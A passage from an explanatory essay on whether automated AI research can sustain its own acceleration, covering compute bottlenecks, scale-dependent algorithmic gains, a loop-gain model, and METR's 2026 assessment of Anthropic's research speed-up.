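Epoch AI estimates a very different ratio for OpenAI, with about nine times as much compute going to other research and development as to final training runs. An error of constant size wouldn't change the estimated elasticity, because the method uses only changes over time. But if companies' ratio of research to training compute changed between 2014 and 2024, both estimates could be wrong.

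The first estimate also depends on the method used to calculate the price of compute. Another method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, and compute imposes a ceiling when the value is below 1. The appendix describes this result as qualitatively similar, even though it crosses the most important threshold. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 gives a ceiling of about 325, so the bottleneck would take a long time to appear. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives an estimate of 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with values on either side of 1.

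### The argument from manufacturing

In a post quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Epoch AI used an estimate from US manufacturing because it had no good one for AI research. The estimate, from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI argued that if AI research were similar, acceleration from better software alone would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

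An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to an r of about −0.4. Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, reconstructed the argument with equal weights and got a maximum speed of about six times today's. Other economic estimates of r range from about −1.2 to −0.15, giving maximum speeds of roughly two to 100 times today's.

These estimates usually come from settings where labour per unit of capital varied by only about a factor of two. Automated AI research could raise that ratio by a factor of thousands. Davidson is right that nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This makes the ceiling uncertain, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is higher.

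His other replies give reasons to expect a higher limit. He finds it implausible that the maximum speed is less than ten times today's, because AI researchers have many ways to save compute that a washing-machine factory lacks. Whether he is right depends on how much compute each of these ways could save.

#### Choosing experiments better

Better researchers choose better experiments and stop the bad ones sooner. Estimates from manufacturing are based on adding workers, but AI could also supply smarter and faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company, though none of them has seen such a situation. If compute stayed the same, this improvement alone would exceed the ceiling of 5.7.

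The possible gain from better judgement depends on how much compute laboratories now waste on failed experiments. Suppose one experiment in five produces a useful improvement. A researcher who never chose a failure would get five times as many improvements from the same chips. A researcher who couldn't avoid failures, but could recognise and stop each one a fifth of the way through, would use the compute of 1.8 full runs on every five experiments and get about 2.8 times as many improvements. In this example better judgement can't bring more than a fivefold gain, unless it also leads to larger improvements.

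Agents don't yet save compute this way. In METR's NanoGPT study, experiments made up most of the cost of the agents' runs, and in the open-ended projects, agents dropped promising ideas after small, uninformative tests. Davidson's reply is therefore stronger as a claim about much better AI researchers than about current ones.

#### Running smaller experiments

If a run with a thousandth of the compute predicts the result of a full run, a laboratory can do a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full run. Researchers already routinely use small runs to predict the results of large ones, and better theory could let them use even smaller runs.

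Whitfill and Wu show why learning from smaller runs may not remove the limit set by compute. In their formula, a company that can learn from runs a thousandth of the full size can do 1,000 times as many experiments, but it gets this gain only once. It gets much more research from its chips, but adding labour still runs into the same kind of limit. To keep raising that limit, cognitive labour has to keep reducing the compute needed to learn the same thing. The method also fails for improvements that don't show up in small runs.

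#### Cheaper runs through better algorithms

Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability and perhaps run twice as many agents. If so, both inputs double, and research effort doubles whatever the value of r.

The two kinds of efficiency may improve at different rates. Suppose agents supply 100 times as much labour and better algorithms let each experiment run on a tenth of the compute. With r at −0.4 and equal weights, research effort rises about 24 times, compared with 3.9 times if experiments need as much compute as before. Even a modest reduction in the compute needed per experiment can therefore raise research effort more than a large further increase in labour.

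More efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same compute only if experiments on models of a given ability stay useful. If the laboratory uses every efficiency gain to train a more capable model, and has to test new ideas close to that model's size, it can run no more of these tests than before. Better algorithms make the final run and the experiments more effective in the same proportion.

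Davidson answers that near-frontier experiments can't have been essential in the past. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell. He sees no sign that algorithmic progress slowed.

His point counts strongly against an elasticity of zero, at which fewer large experiments would have slowed progress no matter how many people worked on the problem. It counts less against an elasticity of 0.7 or 0.8, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and could have partly made up for the loss. Total compute also grew, and some of what looked like algorithmic progress may have depended on that growth.

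#### Changing the method of research

Davidson thinks a laboratory with abundant labour and few chips would reorganise its research to suit. Economists tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to develop production methods that fit a new mix of inputs. A factory may need years for this, but he suggests fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks. In the extreme, enough AI minds could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, although he accepts this would never be practical.

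The time needed may be longer than he suggests, because researchers also have to check that a new research method works. To find out whether a test that uses little compute predicts the results of large training runs, a laboratory has to do some large training runs and compare the results.

Laboratories could also focus on progress that needs the fewest experiments, such as better prompts, tools and supporting software. Davidson thinks one such route would be enough, but Cunningham and colleagues explain why it might produce only a temporary "growth spurt". If a program that speeds up calculations already runs at 50% of the maximum efficiency, perfecting it can at most double its efficiency. And if agents improve only one of several algorithms that a process needs, the time spent on the others limits the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes.

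After weighing these arguments, Davidson expects r to lie between −0.2 and 0. He puts the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, defining an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. With equal weights, his range for r allows a large acceleration before the ceiling matters. But if compute's weight is two-thirds, an r of −0.2 would limit research effort to less than eight times its starting level.

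Even without a ceiling, fixed compute reduces the benefit of extra labour. Ho and Whitfill calculated that when r is zero and compute has a weight of two-thirds, the effective returns to automated research are a third of what they would be if labour were the only input. All their estimates then fall below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

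Small experiments can replace large ones only if they reveal the same improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined this by trying to account for past gains in the efficiency of training language models. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues first trained small models with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much extra compute each needed to reach the same score. Most components saved less than half the compute. The combined changes made a small model 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7 times. Even after adding published estimates for changes they didn't test, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

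They then trained several sizes of the Transformer, introduced in 2017, and of the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. The researchers extrapolated both curves to the amount of compute used for a notable model in 2023.

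| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| Changes that help about equally at all sizes | 2.6 times |
| All changes together | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. With very small training runs, the total gain from all the changes could be as low as 20-fold. Much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may therefore have come from using a few good ideas with more and more compute.

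An estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year can't simply be applied to a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips, because part of that improvement may come from larger training runs. Successive Transformers trained on more compute appear to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with the LSTM. These models all use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Compared with a Transformer that lacks this feature, their advantage stays constant at twofold.

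The figures for 2023 are extrapolations from very small models. The largest Transformer in the comparison had 29 million parameters, and frontier models are at least thousands of times larger, so a small error in the slope of either curve becomes a large error when extrapolated to frontier scale. Scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in slope by 25%. The researchers ran no experiments on training data and covered innovations only up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training.

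By contrast, Ho and colleagues found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that newer methods had little effect on how steeply performance improves with scale. The effect was so small that they left it out of their main model. Their data came from published models that differed in many ways at once, whereas Gundlach and colleagues varied the design in controlled experiments. Those experiments are therefore better evidence for comparing the LSTM with the Transformer, but weaker evidence about the many methods they didn't cover.

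#### Whether small experiments would have found them

Small experiments can sometimes reveal an improvement that depends on scale. The Transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in the smallest comparison, and training a few small models was enough to show that its advantage grew with size. A laboratory could have discovered both facts without a frontier training run, though it would still have needed large amounts of compute to get the full benefit.

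The balance between model size and data is a better example of the danger. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced much of the error in the 2020 recommendation to the use of small models and to details that matter most at small scale, such as which parameters to count. The two recommendations gave similar results at the sizes Kaplan tested but diverged in larger runs.

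Some ideas could even improve large models while making small ones worse. An automated researcher that tested ideas only on small models would reject these. Nobody knows how many such ideas exist, because laboratories that screen ideas with small runs would rarely find them.

#### Whether growing compute shaped the search

The historical pattern may also reflect what researchers looked for, as well as what was available to find. Compute was growing quickly, so they had good reason to look for methods that would work well on much larger machines. An idea that helped only small models would soon have stopped being useful. If compute had stayed fixed, the same researchers might have found more improvements for the machines they had.

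Some evidence supports this explanation. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun worked on a small model with a fixed set of chips and made training about 31 times faster in two years. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year for a fixed and now very modest level of performance. This is much faster than the 20-fold gain over 11 years (about 1.3-fold a year) that Gundlach and colleagues suggest for very small training runs.

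The comparison is inexact because training time can fall when a program makes better use of its chips, even if the number of calculations stays the same. GPT-2 was also larger than the models in the MIT experiments, and many ideas in the speedrun came from laboratories with far more compute. Still, the results show that people can find large gains at small scale when they have a reason to look for them. It is less clear whether those gains would keep improving frontier models without more compute.

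### Experiments that could measure the limit

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of past spending would add little, because the data are poor and automated research would go far beyond anything in them. They propose testing the main assumptions directly.

One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare their progress. Random assignment would remove a problem in company data, where the laboratories with the most chips may also attract the best people. If researchers with small budgets found nearly as many useful improvements as those with large ones, compute would be a weaker bottleneck than the manufacturing estimates suggest.

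Such an experiment would need a wide range of conditions to measure r. With equal weights, a tenfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 2.4 when r is −0.4 and by 3.2 when r is zero. Luck and differences in skill could easily hide a difference that small. With a hundredfold increase, the multiples are 3.9 and 10, which would be much easier to tell apart. Hiring 100 times as many people would be impractical, but a laboratory could run 100 agents instead of one.

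The laboratory would also have to vary the number of chips. If 100 agents did little better than one, they might be short of compute or might be repeating each other's work. Giving the 100 agents ten times as many chips would help separate the two explanations, because the extra chips would make less difference if the agents were repeating each other's work. In the formula, having ten times as many chips raises their research effort 6.3 times when r is −0.4 but only 3.2 times when r is zero.

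A second proposal is to take improvements found in small training runs and test them at increasing sizes. This would show how often the results of small experiments hold at larger scale and how much the gains change. The test should also include some ideas that failed at small scale, because testing only the successes would reveal false successes but miss ideas that a laboratory had wrongly rejected.

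The third is to separate the contribution of better data from that of better algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* has since attempted this in a small test. Ho and Whitfill think a software-driven acceleration would be less likely if most past gains came from data, although AI systems could also improve the data.

The most important tests are expensive. Testing whether an improvement works at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it. One reader of the proposal also doubted that research budgets were the right subject. The reader suggested studying whether AI can do the real tasks, including learning from few examples and continuing to learn while working.

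Companies could provide some of the evidence without running new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish their spending on experimental compute and on inference for research, broken down by type of work and over time. They would also like separate figures for researchers and engineers, because it is hard to tell from total headcount how many people do research. With several years of such data, economists could see whether companies give agents or experiments a larger share of their chips as agents improve, and would no longer have to assume the ratio that undermines Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

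## Whether the loop can sustain itself

Long tasks, scarce feedback, delays and chip shortages all act on the same loop, so their combined effect decides whether AI progress can keep accelerating without outside help. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a model of that combined effect, in which one number, the gain, measures the strength of the whole loop. Acceleration sustains itself when the gain is above 1, just as it does when R is above 1 in Burtsev's model of delays.

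### The gain of the loop

The model extends Charles Jones's 1995 theory of economic growth. In that theory, researchers add to a stock of ideas, and the size of the stock affects how easily they can add more. For AI, the stock is algorithmic efficiency. Its growth rate is the year's additions divided by the existing stock, so the rate rises only if a 1% larger stock leads to additions that are more than 1% larger. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the resulting change in additions is well below 1%, and steady growth has needed more and more research.

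AI adds another route from the stock to the additions, because more efficient algorithms give more capable models, which then help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the links together:

G = return to research × research response × capability response

Each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another.

- The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. It equals λ / (1 − φ), where λ is the percentage increase in new improvements from 1% more effort and φ is the increase from a 1% larger stock. If past progress makes ideas harder to find, φ is negative and the return is lower.
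- The research response is how much research effort rises when models become 1% more capable. Effort combines people, agents and experiments.
- The capability response is how much more capable models become when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

If G is 0.5, a 10% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to roughly another 5%, then 2.5%, and the gains keep shrinking, for a total of about 20% including the first 10%. If G is 1.2, the same 10% improvement leads to another 12%, then 14%, and each gain is larger than the last.

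Irving John Good did not include this condition in his 1965 argument. Even if machines did all the research, G could still be below 1 if new ideas became scarce fast enough.

### How shortages lower it

Most of the factors that could slow the loop do so by limiting how much a better model speeds up research. If agents lack research taste, people still have to choose the projects, and a better model speeds up only the rest of the work. If every idea needs an experiment, the supply of chips soon limits how much a better model can help. A shortage of inference compute also limits the gain, because a laboratory can't run enough copies of a good model to benefit from it.

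In the substitution formula for labour and experimental compute, with equal weights and an r of −0.4, 1% more cognitive labour at first raises research effort by 0.5%. After labour has grown tenfold on the same chips, 1% more raises it by only 0.28%, and after a hundredfold increase by 0.14%. G would fall in the same proportion, to just over a quarter of its starting value after the hundredfold increase. With an r of zero, the gain from 1% more labour would stay at 0.5%.

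Shortages of data and training compute act mainly on the capability response. A better algorithm may not produce a better model without enough practice material or a large enough training run. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that many past gains depended on scale makes a milder version of this plausible.

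G can change as AI improves. A laboratory's G could stay above 1 for a while and then fall because of a shortage, or a better method could raise it again.

### Putting numbers into the model

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale. They define the level of capability as the exponential of the index, so each extra point multiplies capability by the same factor.

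One way to estimate the return to research is to divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, both in logarithms. Efficiency, staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year, so the estimated return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

The estimate of the capability response uses the historical relation between the index and training compute, which has a slope of about 6.5 points per unit of natural log compute. Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2), and tripling it adds about 7.

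With those two values, G is above 1 only if the research response is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one more index point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The best available estimate is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, meaning that they thought they were four times as productive as they would be without AI. Spread over 16 points, this gives

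ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% per point, and G comes to about 0.56. The uplift would have to be nearly twelvefold to bring G to 1 over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

#### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The result can change sides with a different estimate of algorithmic progress. The table keeps everything else the same, including the fourfold uplift.

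| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Estimate from | Return to research | Extra effort needed per index point | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, pretraining at small scale | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, pretraining at frontier scale | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5× | Whitfill and colleagues, all stages | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
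| 10× | Epoch AI, all stages | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew sixfold a year while efficiency tripled, the return to research would be 0.61 and G would be 0.35. This method divides one growth rate by the other, which is valid only while progress is steady, so it is least reliable during an acceleration.

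The fourfold uplift is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high, and it applies to people's tasks rather than to all research effort. If experimental compute has two-thirds of the weight in research, making labour four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, and G falls to 0.19.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the uplift went from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, the research response over those points would be 0.17, enough to put G above 1.

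Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the research response from spending. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the response equals the share of research spending that goes to running agents, multiplied by γ, which measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies. Older estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3. If γ is 0.3, about half of all research spending would have to go to running agents for G to reach 1, and if γ is 0.15, even spending the whole research budget on them would leave G just short of 1. If a tenth of research spending goes to running agents, G is between 0.1 and 0.2.

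This method relies on a share that no company publishes and on estimates of γ that combine two studies with different tasks and models. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They were least certain about how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Narrow gains and growth spurts

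The loop requires only that AI gets better at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones improve at an ordinary pace. This could happen if better algorithms soon made models excellent at optimising code, but the models still lacked practice with customers, factories or patients.

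Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them. Suppose successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency improve a model's broad capabilities by 10%, then 5%, then 2%. Progress outside AI research can then slow down even if the doublings come faster and faster. The authors expect the acceleration to be narrow at first, covering AI research and other work that is easy to check, such as much of mathematics. The acceleration could still spread if agents trained to optimise benchmarks happened to find an algorithm that learns new tasks from a few examples. Davidson's reply to Reed depends on this kind of discovery.

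Even within AI research, agents may speed up only some of the work. If training has two necessary parts whose compute costs add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each part:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the parts start out equally costly and agents improve only A₂, doubling A₂ makes training a third more efficient, and no improvement in A₂ can more than double overall efficiency.

The effect on the loop comes sooner than that. At the start, a 1% increase in A₂ raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, but once A₂ has doubled, the same increase raises it by only 0.33%. If the loop's gain started at 1.5, it would have fallen to 1 by then, and acceleration would stop even though agents were still improving their part of the work. This is the temporary growth spurt that Cunningham and colleagues predict.

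### When revenue buys compute

The calculations so far hold compute fixed, but a company with better models can earn more money, buy more chips and train still better models, which increase its revenue again. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to the model, along with a similar one in which more use of AI produces more training data.

The economic loop could in principle pass the threshold without automated research. The capability response to training compute is the same 6.5, so the loop's gain exceeds 1 if each index point raises revenue by more than about 15% and spending on compute grows at the same rate. To meet that condition in a year when the index rose 15 points, revenue would have to grow tenfold.

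Revenue growth has come close to that rate. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covered. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

These rates probably overstate the strength of the loop. Revenue also rises when customers discover existing products, and a company that takes customers from a rival adds nothing to the industry's total. AI companies pay for much of their compute with investors' money, so their budgets depend partly on investors' expectations. Chips and data centres take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

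The economic loop is therefore likely to be slower than the research loop, but it would still matter if a shortage of compute was keeping G just below 1.

### Other estimates of the loop

In a 2025 Forethought paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen once AI systems did all AI research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The research response and the capability response then multiply to 1, so G equals the return to research.

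They think this return may well be high enough. Forethought's central estimate is that software efficiency has to double about five times before software progress runs twice as fast, which corresponds to a return of about 1.2. That leaves little room for other limits. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in research and the elasticity of substitution is 1, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, G falls to 0.4.

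Eth and Davidson don't really contradict Cunningham and colleagues. Both put the return to research near 1, but they describe different laboratories. In Eth and Davidson's, AI does all the work and the supply of labour grows with every improvement in software, while Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic in 2026, where AI mainly assists people.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated how far such an acceleration could go before software reached its limits. They varied the initial speed-up from automation, the return to research and the distance to those limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. These odds rest more on their informed guesses about the inputs than on measurement.

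Ramez Naam is much more sceptical and estimates that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, which corresponds to a G of 0.1 to 0.2. The spending method gives the same range if a tenth of research spending goes to agents. Published estimates of G therefore range from about 0.1 to slightly above 1, mostly because nobody has measured the research response.

Forecasters have also disagreed. In a METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about autonomy, so it could come true even if the growth rate of effective compute does not triple.

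### What staff say about their own productivity

Reported uplift has risen quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an early 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, as well as Anthropic's figure of 4 times. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff put the uplift from the company's most capable internal model at about 12 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

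People are poor judges of how much AI helps them in their work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR considered the October polls very weak evidence too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that staff had put little effort into their answers, and that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

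A twelvefold uplift over 16 index points would just meet the threshold of 15% per point. But the staff were using a newer model than Claude Opus 4.8, so the uplift is spread over more than 16 points. Over 25 points, it would be about 10% per point, which is below the threshold.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the test in the July version. The test requires that overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, or that Anthropic expects them to. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

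In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

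METR's own study followed on 5 November. A small team spent 11 weeks examining benchmark scores of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of the company's models had risen since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

Estimates of the acceleration vary with the models and methods used. The table adds figures from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

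| Estimate | Acceleration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5× | thezvi |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× | Infobae |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) | The Indian Express |
| METR, with other companies' models added | 1.4× | Lorica |
| METR, range across methods of analysis | 1.1–2.9× | Lorica |
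| METR's overall judgement | about 2× (plausibly 1.3–3×) | Infobae |

The Associated Press' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. METR's team disagreed somewhat about the evidence but believed the rate of progress had doubled.

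The team was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If that share is applied to the 1.9× estimate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so its help alone would make the pace about 1.7 times the old one. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting researchers, but there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

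Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster.

The index has other limits besides those caused by redaction. It consists largely of well-specified tasks with clear answers, the kind that models learn best through reinforcement learning, so it could rise quickly without similar gains in judgement. METR has better evidence for what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration than for what they call a broad one. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison.

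The choice of baseline also matters for Anthropic's threshold. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR's baseline was the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra, who didn't take part in METR's study or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

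#### What a doubling implies about labour

Cotra argues that researchers' own work must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

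Software progress in turn needs experiments as well as labour. If the two have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold. She notes that this is close to the twelvefold uplift that staff reported, but the agreement is weak support for her estimate because METR has little trust in the polls.

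Her calculation also bears on the argument about compute for experiments. With equal weights and an r of −0.4, tripling research effort on the same chips would take 22 times as much labour. If compute had two-thirds of the weight, tripling it would be impossible, because extra labour could raise research effort by a factor of at most 2.8. So if AI caused most of a twofold acceleration, the tightest compute limits are unlikely to hold at Anthropic today. Better algorithms may have let the company learn more from each chip, which the simple formula leaves out.

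METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

### A faster pace without self-sustaining acceleration

A loop that can't sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. In the model, the total pace P is the pace P₀ that outside inputs would produce without the loop, plus the loop's own contribution, which is G times P once the pace has settled. This gives

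P = P₀ / (1 − G)

| G | Settled pace, compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25× |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0.67 | 3× |
| 0.9 | 10× |
| 1 or more | Never settles |

METR's estimate of 1.9× corresponds to a G of about 0.47, and its wider range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to 0.23 to 0.67. The estimate is close to the G of 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. At that value, their model predicts that the loop would roughly double the pace of progress but couldn't sustain itself. If hiring and chip purchases stopped growing, P₀ would fall, and progress would slow with it.

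The calculation can't rule out a stronger loop, though, because it assumes that the pace has settled. A loop with a G of 1.2 would also reach a twofold speed-up before going higher. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. One year of faster progress is weak evidence for that extrapolation.

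The past year's progress is only limited evidence about whether the loop can sustain itself. Thezvi accepts that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. The apple-picking model also predicts a single jump when a new agent reaches more of the available improvements. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes the single-jump explanation harder to defend, but they cover only a few more months.

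A clearer test would keep outside inputs fixed. A laboratory could give one team the same people and chips for several years, let it use each new model, and record how long each doubling of algorithmic efficiency took. If the first doubling took eight months and φ were zero, the fifth would take about 27 months with a G of 0.56 and less than five months with a G of 1.2. Few companies would keep a team's chips fixed for that long, but they could instead adjust their existing records for growth in staff and compute.

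A slowdown in compute growth would provide similar evidence. OpenAI has projected that its own compute growth will slow from about 2028. If that happens and G is below 1, progress should slow too. Continued acceleration would suggest that G is above 1, unless staff and spending on data had grown faster to compensate.

The research response is easier to measure in the near term. A company could randomly assign teams to an older or a newer model and compare how much they achieve with the same compute. A new model two index points better would have to raise research effort by more than about 30% to put G above 1. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would show whether people inside a laboratory think labour or compute is limiting their progress.

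According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The analysis would add little to METR's if it only gave another estimate of the yearly pace. Quarterly figures for capability, staff, experimental compute and agent use would let outsiders see whether the pace was still rising after adjusting for inputs, but these are also the figures most likely to interest Anthropic's competitors.
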